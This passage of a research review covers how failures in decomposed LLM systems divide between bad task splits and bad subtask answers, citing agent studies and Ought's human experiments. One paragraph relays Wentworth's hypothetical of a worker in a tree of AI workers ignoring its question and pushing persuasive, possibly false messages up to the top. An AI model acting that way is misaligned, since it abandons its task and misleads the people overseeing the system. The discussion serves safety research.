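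*When RAG Meets Query Planning* separates the types of error more clearly. It attributes 36% of failures to planning, mostly because the system didn't recognise which subquestions depended on others, and 32% to retrieval. In another 19%, the system put correct subanswers together wrongly, which is a combination error in the strict sense. The last 13% come from problems in the final write-up, such as an ambiguous name or a broken format.

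The planning shares in these two recent systems are higher than the 5% and 12% from 2023. This would be expected if answering improves faster than splitting, but the comparison is weak because the question sets differ. Also, neither recent analysis has a category for answers that were right but scored as wrong, and leaving out scoring faults raises the 12% to 28%.

### Failures in groups of agents

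Cemri and colleagues studied seven systems in which several agents work together, including some that imitate the departments of a software company. The systems mostly used GPT-4o and Claude 3. Six annotators read more than 200 records, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures they found into 14 types.

| Category | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8% | disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
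| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | 21.3% | stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking wrongly |

The largest category includes the system's design, but its share can't be read as the share of bad splits, because none of its five types means choosing the wrong subtasks. Repeating a step or losing the conversation history can happen under a perfect split. Disobeying the task specification could be either a split error or a leaf error, and both would get the same label. If a user wants a hotel for under 100 euros, a planner that leaves the limit out of every subtask makes a split error, while a worker that ignores a clearly stated limit makes a leaf error.

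Some bad splits are probably counted in the second category instead. When a worker receives a subtask without the context it needs, it may look as if another agent withheld information or as if the worker should have asked for clarification. The 41.8% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of failures caused by bad splits.

A diagram of the method in the same paper gives different percentages for the three categories (37%, 31% and 31%), probably from an earlier round of labelling. Cemri and colleagues conclude that many failures come from how the agents are organised, and they expect that better models alone won't fix them. They compare this to human organisations, where skilled people can still fail if the structure is bad. The labels are compatible with this view, but a more capable model might follow specifications better and lose track of conversations less often.

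### Longer tasks

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* studies how failures change as tasks get longer, measuring length by the smallest number of actions that would complete the task. Buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, for example, even if an agent wastes fifty actions. The researchers lengthened operating system and database tasks by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks, and lengthened website and simulated robot tasks by joining several separate tasks into one. They collected over 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 across all four kinds of task.

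They sorted failures into seven categories, and planning and memory failures came to dominate as the tasks grew longer. The planning category consists of sub-plan errors and action errors. A sub-plan error is a bad division or ordering of the work, such as a robot's plan to stack blocks before clearing the space for them. An action error is a wrong choice of what to do next. For example, a web agent that had to find the answer with the most votes didn't change the sorting from newest to top, so it cited an answer with few votes. Sub-plan errors are split errors, but many action errors are closer to leaf errors, so a growing share of planning failures doesn't necessarily mean a growing share of bad splits.

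Planning failures can also start as memory failures. An agent that forgets a condition halfway through may write a plan that breaks it, and because the categories can overlap, such a run can count as both. The researchers see this as an advantage, because a developer who knows that the agent forgot the condition can add a way to track conditions instead of trying to improve the planning. But the overlap also affects the measure of the split's share, because the planning figure includes failures that better memory would have prevented.

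Lengthening a task by adding separate jobs mainly gives the agent more to keep track of, because the instructions already split the work. Adding steps that depend on each other gives it more to plan, so a rise in planning failures would be better evidence about splitting if it came from this second kind of task.

### Who applies the labels

Most researchers who analysed question-answering systems labelled failures of systems they had built themselves. They know how each part works, but their categories tend to follow the system's parts. Yoran and colleagues point out that theirs mostly do, which helps in deciding what to improve next. Such categories may not separate split errors from other errors if the system has no separate splitter or if its last step does several jobs.

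Studies with several labellers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the first round of the MAST study, three annotators labelled the same five records, and their agreement score was only 0.24. They then rewrote, merged and split the definitions over further rounds until the score reached 0.88. OpenAI's o1 model later agreed with the experts at 0.77. The low first score shows how much the labels depended on definitions that the annotators worked out together. Another group working from the same records might have settled on different definitions.

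In HORIZON, agreement between two people was 0.61 on a sample of 40 runs, while agreement between a language model and the human labels was 0.84. The researchers had calibrated the model against expert labels, which may explain the higher figure. A model that closely matches one group's judgement can label thousands of runs consistently, but it will also repeat any mistakes in that judgement.

*D²Plan* (2026) describes a search system with a separate planner. It used Gemini 3 Pro to label the first error in each faulty run, on 200 questions from each of two sets. The model's labels agreed with 100 human labels at 0.72. Labelling only the first error tends to favour blaming the split, as the earliest-step rule does. The planner reduced several kinds of error, but a larger share of the remaining failures were ones in which the system detected a bad search, rewrote the query several times and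 still found nothing.

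## What happens when only the splitting or only the answering is improved?

Several groups have improved one part of a system and kept the rest the same to measure how much a repair helps, which can't be determined by counting the faults in failed runs. Their results differ. In one search system, a stronger splitter raised the score about four times as much as a stronger searcher did. On live websites, however, agents failed most of their tasks even with good plans to follow.

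### A stronger splitter in a search system

Cai and colleagues, whose system made an error about the earl's grandmother when a small model split the question, tested the same six models at both splitting and answering. Five were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The sixth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has roughly 167 times as many as the smallest Qwen3 model.

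One experiment changed only the main agent, which writes the subquestions, and always used Qwen3-1.7B as the searcher. The other changed only the searcher and always used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the main agent. Both used Qwen3-32B to write the final answers and ran each question four times, on 3,869 questions from five sets, most of which need several facts. The scores below are exact match, the percentage of answers with the same wording as the reference answer.

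| Model | As main agent, with the smallest searcher | As searcher, with the largest main agent | In both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9 | 39.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 40.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3 | 40.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9 | 40.5 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.8 |

Replacing the smallest main agent with the largest added 11.3 points, while the same change to the searcher added 2.6. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning instead of their wording, the gains were 15.9 points for the main agent and 3.8 for the searcher.

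Size alone doesn't explain the main agent's gain. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters added only 0.2 points, while replacing Qwen3-32B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash added 5.2, nearly half of the total gain. That last step also switched to another developer's model, which was trained differently.

The two experiments also have different starting points. The better searcher added its 2.6 points when the main agent was already strong, and how much an improvement adds often depends on which improvement is made first. Cai and colleagues didn't try their largest searcher with a weak main agent, but the last column gives partial evidence. With Qwen3-14B as the main agent, replacing the smallest searcher with another copy of Qwen3-14B raised the score from 32.3 to 36.6, which is a larger gain than 2.6 points from a smaller upgrade. With Qwen3-4B as the main agent, a matching searcher lowered the score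 slightly. None of these gains comes close to 11 points, but the value of a better searcher depends on the main agent it works with.

### What the eleven points include

Besides splitting the problem, the main agent reads the searchers' reports and decides what to ask next and when it has enough evidence, for up to four rounds. If a searcher returns the wrong person, a strong main agent may notice and ask again. The correction would count toward the main agent's results, even though it fixed a leaf error.

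Larger models have also memorized more facts. Without search, DeepSeek answered 36.7% of the same questions exactly right, compared with 18.6% for Qwen3-32B. Cai and colleagues therefore chose Qwen3-32B to write the final answers, and they excluded 256 questions that the main agent had answered without using any subquestions. They also instructed the main agent not to put guesses into its subquestions. But a model that has memorized who the earl's father was is more likely to write subquestions about the right family, so some of the 11 points may come from memory.

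PopQA's questions ask for single facts, so there is little to split. A stronger main agent still raised the share of answers that the model judge accepted by about 7 points there, compared with 15 to 20 points on the other four sets. Those 7 points probably come from skills other than splitting, such as better wording and better decisions about when to stop. They give only a rough estimate of how much of the gain on the other sets is unrelated to splitting, because these skills may matter more or less in longer searches.

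The small searcher, Qwen3-1.7B, searched more than once for only 11 of the 6,348 subquestions it received on 3,000 training questions. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 40% of its subquestions. To correct the small model's tendency to stop after one search, Cai and colleagues trained it on 2,168 examples, including cases where one search had failed and two had succeeded. The system's score rose from 39.2 to 41.8, the same as with the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the searcher, so reducing leaf errors helped here too. All the questions were in English and the searches used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so the balance may be different on the open web.

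### Good plans on live websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* describes a test in which agents received good plans to carry out. The test used 104 tasks on real websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the customer's home store. Experts had already marked the points that any successful attempt must pass through. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, turned these points into short written plans, which the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

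GPT-5 nano then worked through the plans, choosing actions such as clicking a link or filling in a form. It completed every step of the plan in 38.5% of the tasks and achieved the user's goal in 36.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17.3%. Each model failed on about 64% of the tasks or more, and better planning alone could hardly fix these failures because the plans were already about as good as people could make them.

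The agents mostly had trouble reading the page and noticing what their actions had done. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open didn't work. In one case, an agent that had to filter a list for the safety department instead clicked a "Safety" button, which led to a page about the company's safety practices. In another, an agent tried to choose an amusement park from a menu, failed, and repeated the attempt twice more.

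The researchers also had the models write their own plans, either in plain language or in PDDL, a formal planning notation that specifies each step's conditions and effects.

| | Human plans | GPT-5 nano, plain language | GPT-5 nano, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per plan | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Actions per task | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| Human steps missing from the plan | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Human steps broken into several | – | 29.5% | 22.7% |
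| Model's steps that match no human step | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The models rarely left anything out. They mostly added steps, some of which assumed things about a website that the model hadn't seen yet. The agents did worse with the models' plain-language plans than with human plans, but only slightly worse with the models' PDDL plans. Still, about 70% of the finer divisions helped by breaking a step the agent couldn't carry out whole into steps it could, though dividing an already compact step could make it harder.

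When an attempt failed, the agent could write one new plan and try again. This substantially raised the success rate, even though the new plans were less similar to the human ones. For example, the share of human steps missing from PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of that rise may be because agents that kept their old plan were instructed to list only the remaining steps. The researchers suggest that an agent writes a more workable plan after it has explored the site. But replanning also gave the agent another attempt, and the researchers didn't compare it with retrying the old plan for the same number of actions.

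The figures are approximate because GPT-5 nano also judged success. People agreed with it on 43 of 50 final results and 41 of 50 individual steps. The agents saw the pages only as text, and all three models are small, so stronger models would probably carry out the same plans better.

### When a few steps are much harder than the rest

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, removed splitting from the experiment by giving language models the best strategy for each of two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces swap ends along a row with one empty cell, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13.

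A separate model call made each move. It received the rules, the strategy and the current board, and returned the next move and the new board. This split is always sound, because the puzzle is solved if every call returns the right move and board. A wrong board is a leaf error, and no later call can correct it because each call takes the board as given.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors were spread evenly. OpenAI's o4-mini got any given step wrong at most 8% of the time with up to 12 disks. Majority voting removes most errors that rare, as long as they are independent. In Checkers Jumping, the model was nearly always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting lowers accuracy on such steps. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, the majority of 5 attempts is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 15%.

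The table gives the percentage of Checkers Jumping puzzles that each method solved completely.

| Method | o4-mini, n = 11 | o4-mini, n = 12 | o4-mini, n = 13 | GPT-5.2, n = 14 | GPT-5.2, n = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Voting on each move | 76 | 16 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 | 100 | 100 |

The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the wrong board. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop one red piece from a long row of identical ones. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces might help, though they didn't test it.

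Their own remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If all the replies agree, it accepts that move. If they don't, it asks the model to play eight moves ahead, starting both from the current board and from the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, counts the current move in each remaining sequence as a vote, and repeats this until one move leads by three votes.

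LEAD works because a step can be hard to start with but easy to reach from earlier moves. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD keeps the same model and gives each call a larger piece of the puzzle. The original split was sound by definition, but its pieces were too small for this model. LEAD isn't always better, since plain voting solved more puzzles with Qwen3-235B at n = 14. It also uses more tokens, about 7 million per puzzle for o4-mini at n = 13, against 1.5 million for voting.

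### Splits written by people

Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, ran an early version of the supplied-split experiment. They took 50 questions from each of eight datasets and split them by hand into simpler ones, which GPT-3 answered in order, with a calculator doing the arithmetic. By the researchers' own assessment, these splits corrected more than 60% of the errors GPT-3 made on the original questions.

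That figure covers very different kinds of question. On HotpotQA, GPT-3's F1 score rose only from 72.0 to 78.5. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 31.1 to 82.5, but the researchers had built those splits from formulas supplied with the problems. One problem is to find the length of a train that travels at 180 km/h and takes six seconds to pass a pole. The subquestions were 0.2778 × 180, then that result × 6. Once those subquestions are written, only arithmetic is left. The gain on MathQA is therefore a poor guide to what better splitting could do for a system that has to find the formula itself.

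Patel and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to write splits for three of the sets, which allows a rough comparison of human and model splits. In both tests, the answerer was RoBERTa, a smaller model that picks phrases out of a text, again with the calculator. The two tests used different samples, so each has its own score without a split.

| Question set | No split | GPT-3's splits | No split | Human splits |
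|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 14.1 | 32.1 | 49.5 |
| DROP | 22.8 | 3.8 | 25.6 | 66.1 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 7.4 | 17.4 | 2.0 | 58.0 |

On HotpotQA and DROP, the human splits raised the score and GPT-3's lowered it, which shows that bad splits can be worse than none. GPT-3 often chose the wrong operation for the last step. For a question about how many yards longer the longest touchdown pass was than the shortest, its last step was to find which was greater instead of the difference. Current models split such questions far better, so the low scores are mainly of historical interest.

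Even when humans split the questions, wrong answers to the sub-questions still made some final answers wrong. To count the cities that Venice tried to take in a war, GPT-3 first had to list them. It included places that the Ottomans had attacked, and counted 14 instead of 10.

### Plans that an agent doesn't follow

An agent can have a good plan and be able to carry out each step, yet not follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* examines this on several kinds of task, including 134 household tasks from ALFWorld and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

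The researchers first compared an agent with no written plan to one that wrote a plan before starting. Both chose one action at a time. They then built four executors, the parts of a system that carry out the plan, each of which enforces a different way of working. The first follows a fixed plan, and the second revises the plan after each step. The third divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. The fourth writes several competing plans, tries each, and lets a judge pick the best result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

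| Way of working | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No written plan | 44.0 | 38.4 |
| Written plan, ordinary agent | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3 | 39.5 |
| Subgoals handed to workers | 84.0 | 44.2 |
| Several competing plans | 91.8 | 40.0 |
| Agent chooses one of the four | 72.1 | 41.5 |

A written plan alone made little difference, and the agent did slightly worse with one on the software repairs. With the best executor for each set, success rose from 48.0% to 91.8% on the household tasks and from 36.0% to 44.2% on the repairs. The researchers attribute this mainly to better execution. By their measure, the ordinary agent followed its plan in order in only about a quarter of its runs on either set. But that measure is not very reliable, because the program that checked the order agreed only weakly with human reviewers,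 who agreed just as weakly with each other.

The large gains come from both execution and splitting, because the executors also revise the plan or divide the task into subgoals. The closest test of execution alone is the executor that follows a fixed plan, which added about 8 points on ALFWorld and 1 on the repairs. The executor with several competing plans also gets several tries at each task. When the researchers gave the ordinary agent three tries and the same judge, the competing plans still scored 12 to 38 points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model, so extra tries don't explain the whole gain.

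The researchers also learned which executor was best only after trying all four. When the agent chose the executor itself, it did worse than the best executor in both sets. Its choices were no better than assigning the same mix of executors to tasks at random.

The study also had a language model grade the plans from 0 to 3, and the grades were almost unrelated to success. On ALFWorld, the plans that the agent revised after each step averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while the competing plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. This limits the use of plan grades for finding split errors, because the grades can't explain why some runs fail when nearly every plan gets a high grade.

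### A pilot in which planning hurt

The most striking result against splitting comes from a small pilot in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026). The pilot used a search agent whose work must pass several checks before the system accepts it. Most of the checks are simple programs that test, for instance, whether an answer is empty or of the right type. The agent ran on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and answered questions that need four linked facts. Among the versions with checks, 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 that worked on the question whole.

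One plan failed on a question that asked for the son of an Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of a continent for England. The question identified the continent only as the one where Ignacio Esparza was born. The planner's first subquestion asked for the region of Esparza's birth, and the agent correctly found Guadalajara in Mexico. The second should have asked for the continent, but it asked for the navigator father of a person whose name is associated with that region, and the agent found somebody irrelevant. The next subquestion was about the east coast of "the region" in that answer, although the answer was a person, and the agent answered James Cook. The right answer to the original question was Sebastian Cabot. The checks accepted every intermediate answer because each one was of the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. This was a split error, but it doesn't explain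 the gap between 1 and 12, because the agents without a plan also failed this question.

The comparison is weak evidence about splitting because it used only five questions. The 15 runs without a plan were three passes through those questions, and the agent got the same four right each time. Afoud and Wu report that repeated runs with a plan also gave identical results, but that can't be quite right, since the main planning version succeeded once in ten runs and two identical passes would give an even number of successes. In any case, the comparison is effectively between roughly four questions right out of five and one or none. If the planner got one right, a gap that large would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time even if planning made no difference.

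The subquestions in a plan also had to share a limited number of steps. With four subquestions and a limit of twelve steps, each got three steps, just enough to search, read a passage and report an answer. An agent whose first search failed could not try again. First searches often failed because the search tool matched keywords and found only two-thirds of the necessary passages on average. A larger limit or a better search tool might have changed the result with the same plans.

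Afoud and Wu draw no statistical conclusions from the pilot. In informal trials with larger models, they found that a planner helped agents that had no checks.

### Does the task decide where the bottleneck is?

Most of these results fit a simple explanation, that improving the harder part of a task helps most. Better splitting will help most when each fact is easy to look up but it is hard to work out how the facts relate, and better answering will help most when the plan is obvious but individual steps are hard. The earl's question has easy lookups and a relation that a small model misread. The web tasks needed about three steps, and small models struggled to carry them out. In Checkers Jumping, the strategy was given, but a few boards were very hard to write down.

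The explanation risks being circular if the only evidence that the relations were hard is that better splitting helped. The question sets used by Cai and colleagues give an independent sign of where the difficulty lies, because PopQA asks for single facts and the others ask for several linked ones. The table shows the gain in the percentage of answers the model judge accepted when each role went from the smallest model to the largest.

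| Question set | Facts per question | Gain from a better main agent | Gain from a better searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | several | 19.8 | 5.4 |
| HotpotQA | several | 18.3 | 4.4 |
| MuSiQue | several | 17.1 | 5.9 |
| Bamboogle (only 109 questions) | several | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | one | 6.9 | −2.0 |

The main agent mattered most where there were relations to work out, as the explanation predicts. But it also predicts that a better searcher should help most on PopQA, where the lookup is the only difficulty, and it didn't help there at all. The search engine and the copy of Wikipedia may have set the limit instead, since both searchers used the same ones and improving the splitting or the answering doesn't change them.

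Pushkin and Abbé provide a better test because they measured the difficulty of each step separately, by sampling it 25 or 50 times. The steps were about equally easy in the Tower of Hanoi, where voting works well, but varied widely in difficulty in Checkers Jumping, where voting fails on the hard ones. They also found that the hard steps were largely different for different models. Difficulty therefore depends on both the task and the model, and changing the model can move the bottleneck. For example, if a stronger model carried out the web tasks, planning might become the main limit.

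The explanation fits ALFWorld less well. Bad subgoals caused few failures in the separate study of ALFWorld agents described earlier. Yet success nearly doubled when an agent could try several plans or hand out subgoals. Agents there seem to have trouble keeping to a plan over many steps and changing it when something goes wrong, which is neither choosing the subquestions nor answering them.

The pilot by Afoud and Wu seems to contradict the search experiments. Both used questions with several linked facts, and both included models with about 8 billion parameters. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, dividing the work between two copies of Qwen3-8B raised the exact-match score from 24.3 to 31.7. In the pilot, planning made results much worse. One difference is that Cai and colleagues' main agent saw each round of reports before it asked more, so after reading that someone was born in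 Mexico, it could have asked for the continent. The pilot's planner wrote all the subquestions before seeing any answer. If the relations are the hard part, splitting can help or hurt depending on its quality, as it did when GPT-3 wrote the splits in 2022.

A developer can test the answerer on its own, before building anything larger, by giving it subquestions known to be good and counting how many it gets right. The web study ran nearly this test, and the best of its three models completed only 38.5% of the plans. Cai and colleagues didn't report the equivalent figure for their searchers. Their results stayed flat with larger searchers, which suggests that the figure was high, but a limit in the search engine would produce the same pattern.

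## Do people find good splits, and do they notice bad ones?

In most of the experiments so far, the splits came from a language model or from researchers who had time to get them right. But supervising AI by decomposition requires people to find sound splits for hard questions, often with little time and context, and to notice unsound ones. Ought tested both abilities with human participants between 2018 and 2020, and psychologists had been studying the second since the 1970s.

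### Ten minutes each

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested a game called relay programming. One player works on a hard programming problem for ten minutes, then passes notes and code to a player who hasn't seen the problem. Ought ran the game in the autumn of 2018 with problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours, and solved four of the problems.

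That is a poor result, but it is little evidence about whether people can split such problems. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The average problem got seven attempts, or 70 minutes, and Ought had expected the relay to be slower than working alone, so many problems probably ran out of players. Ought also points out that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so it is hard to blame the failures on dividing the work.

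The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program handled a number's first digit wrongly. Every later player inherited this answering error, and the last one finished without fixing it. Each player had ten minutes, which was enough to add to the program but not to recheck it. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by 0.00000001.

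One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, this player needed all ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For one puzzle about prime numbers, the task was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. Bugs were much harder to hand over, because finding one often required understanding both the puzzle and the program.

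Useful turns therefore often improved the split. Ought lists three strategies that seemed to help: planning the next player's turn, writing tests for parts of the solution, and keeping a list of tasks marked as ready or still too vague. Players usually needed several turns to learn to make small contributions and leave the problem in a better state, instead of trying to get as far as possible themselves.

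Around the same time, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which software made 7 to 10 participants, from OpenAI and similar organisations, work through a tree of questions. They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and in most sessions each person had 90 seconds to work on a piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that the time limit made people frantic and that limiting the number of characters each person could read and write would work better.

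Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time, who directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether decomposition works. This is close to supplying known good answers. If the larger question is still answered wrongly, the error is more likely to come from the split. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

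### Judging one step of an argument

A person who can't find a good split might still recognise a bad one. Ought (2020) tested this with arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. One person read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and then wrote an argument for the claim whether or not it was true. The longer arguments consisted of several subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second person, who had also read the review, chose quotations that counted against each step.

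The judges never saw the review, and each judged a step without seeing the others. Some read a subclaim and its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others read the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if every subclaim was, in effect judging whether the split was sound. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covers 49 arguments (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones) and 2,722 judgments. Ought mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so it combined the judgments using the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

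| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did little better than rejecting every claim, which would have sorted 51% correctly. The arguments helped, but most true claims still failed. Adding subclaims gave no clear advantage over quotations alone, even though some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on them. For the longer arguments, each step had seven or eight judges on average, and the best setting rejected a step if roughly the most sceptical of them put it below 23%. With a setting nearer the middle of the judges' opinions, 9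 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

In 8 of those 9 false positives, the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's political statements, its criticism of Chinese communism, its politically charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. These seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges missed this split error even though they could see all the subclaims.

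The person arguing against the claim had read the review but couldn't help, because the rules allowed only quotations and no single quotation could show that the reviewer hadn't praised the politics. Ought proposed letting critics write their own claims but hadn't tested this.

Missing context caused other mistakes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The review contained clear evidence that they were adults, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, but it was too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. Missing context also hurt true claims. One reviewer spent a paragraph on the everyday insults that a woman called Ruth endures. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, but no single sentence does. Themes disappeared in a similar way when GPT-3 summarised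 novels passage by passage.

These figures come from a small and rather artificial test. Ought's staff wrote the arguments, with instructions to choose claims that suited short arguments. The judges also disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimates were above 50% for most steps, including steps whose claims were false.

### A dispute about whether people can factor problems

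In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, argued that the hard part of decomposing a problem is finding the split and that people are generally bad at it. He thought anybody who had worked for a company with more than a dozen people would know this from experience, though he presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant and described his considered views as kinder. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law draw up a contract together. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract, even though people have had a financial incentive to solve this problem for centuries. The pair's difficulty resembles the forgotten insurance, since the owner may not know which details matter legally and the lawyer may not know to ask.

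Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as a production line, and he is more optimistic about mathematics. He objects to making decomposition the main way of keeping AI safe, because people would then have to split every subproblem, and a single one they couldn't split would defeat the approach. But an unsplittable subproblem matters only if a worker can't answer it directly, and a different split higher up might avoid it.

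He also used the relay game as evidence. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Ought's records only partly support this account. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, for example, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he had expected the relay to go badly. Before anybody had played, he considered a puzzle that asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. Shlegeris had thought he would probably solve it alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns, because explaining things is difficult, even between two copies of the same person. For a 45-minute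 problem, he thought a later player might well read the question and solve it without using the notes, which is close to what Wentworth had heard. Since both men expected the relay to do badly, its results can't show which of them was right.

Their disagreement is about how far groups of people resemble large trees of AI workers. Shah gave several differences:

- People in an organisation often have aims of their own, whereas he imagines an AI worker that simply tries to do its task.
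- If all the workers are copies of one model, developers need to work out a good procedure only once, however many workers use it.
- If every worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any human organisation could employ.

Wentworth found the point about procedures persuasive, but thought that if the case depended on it, researchers should urgently test it with people. He found the argument from size weak, because organisations' problems seem to get worse as they grow. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, supported Shah on the workers' aims, arguing that economists mostly explain inefficient organisations by assuming that their members want different things, and copies of one worker might not. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who largely shared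 a goal and still had a lot of trouble coordinating.

Wentworth also described a failure that can happen without bad intentions. A worker deep in the tree might ignore its question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each level passes it on, whether or not it is true. A huge tree generates many such messages, and the most persuasive ones reach the top. Dai, who was sceptical of the scheme for other reasons, wanted a clearer argument for why this would happen among workers who share a goal.

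Wentworth's case would be weaker if experiments showed that a team of copies, each seeing only its own piece, could match an expert on problems that neither the team nor its designers had chosen. Shah's would be weaker if identical workers with a well-rehearsed procedure still did worse than a single worker with the same total time. The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because Wentworth was already more optimistic about mathematics and the agents shared their notes.

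### Seeing a missing branch

Ought's judges had to notice a gap in an unfamiliar argument. A 1978 experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, described in their *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), tested whether people notice omissions when the subject is familiar. The omissions were from a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. This one showed why a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

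Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two versions with three of the main branches removed. All estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each remaining branch caused. The instructions stated that the branches probably didn't cover every possibility, so there was a branch for other problems. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share into that branch. The researchers later gave the full tree and one of the shortened ones to car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

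| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if nothing had been overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

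The last column shows the total share that the full-tree group gave to the removed branches and other problems. Students who saw the first shortened tree should have given other problems 39 points more than the full-tree group did, but they gave only 6 more. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share was 43%, compared with 26% in the full-tree group. A second study found the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

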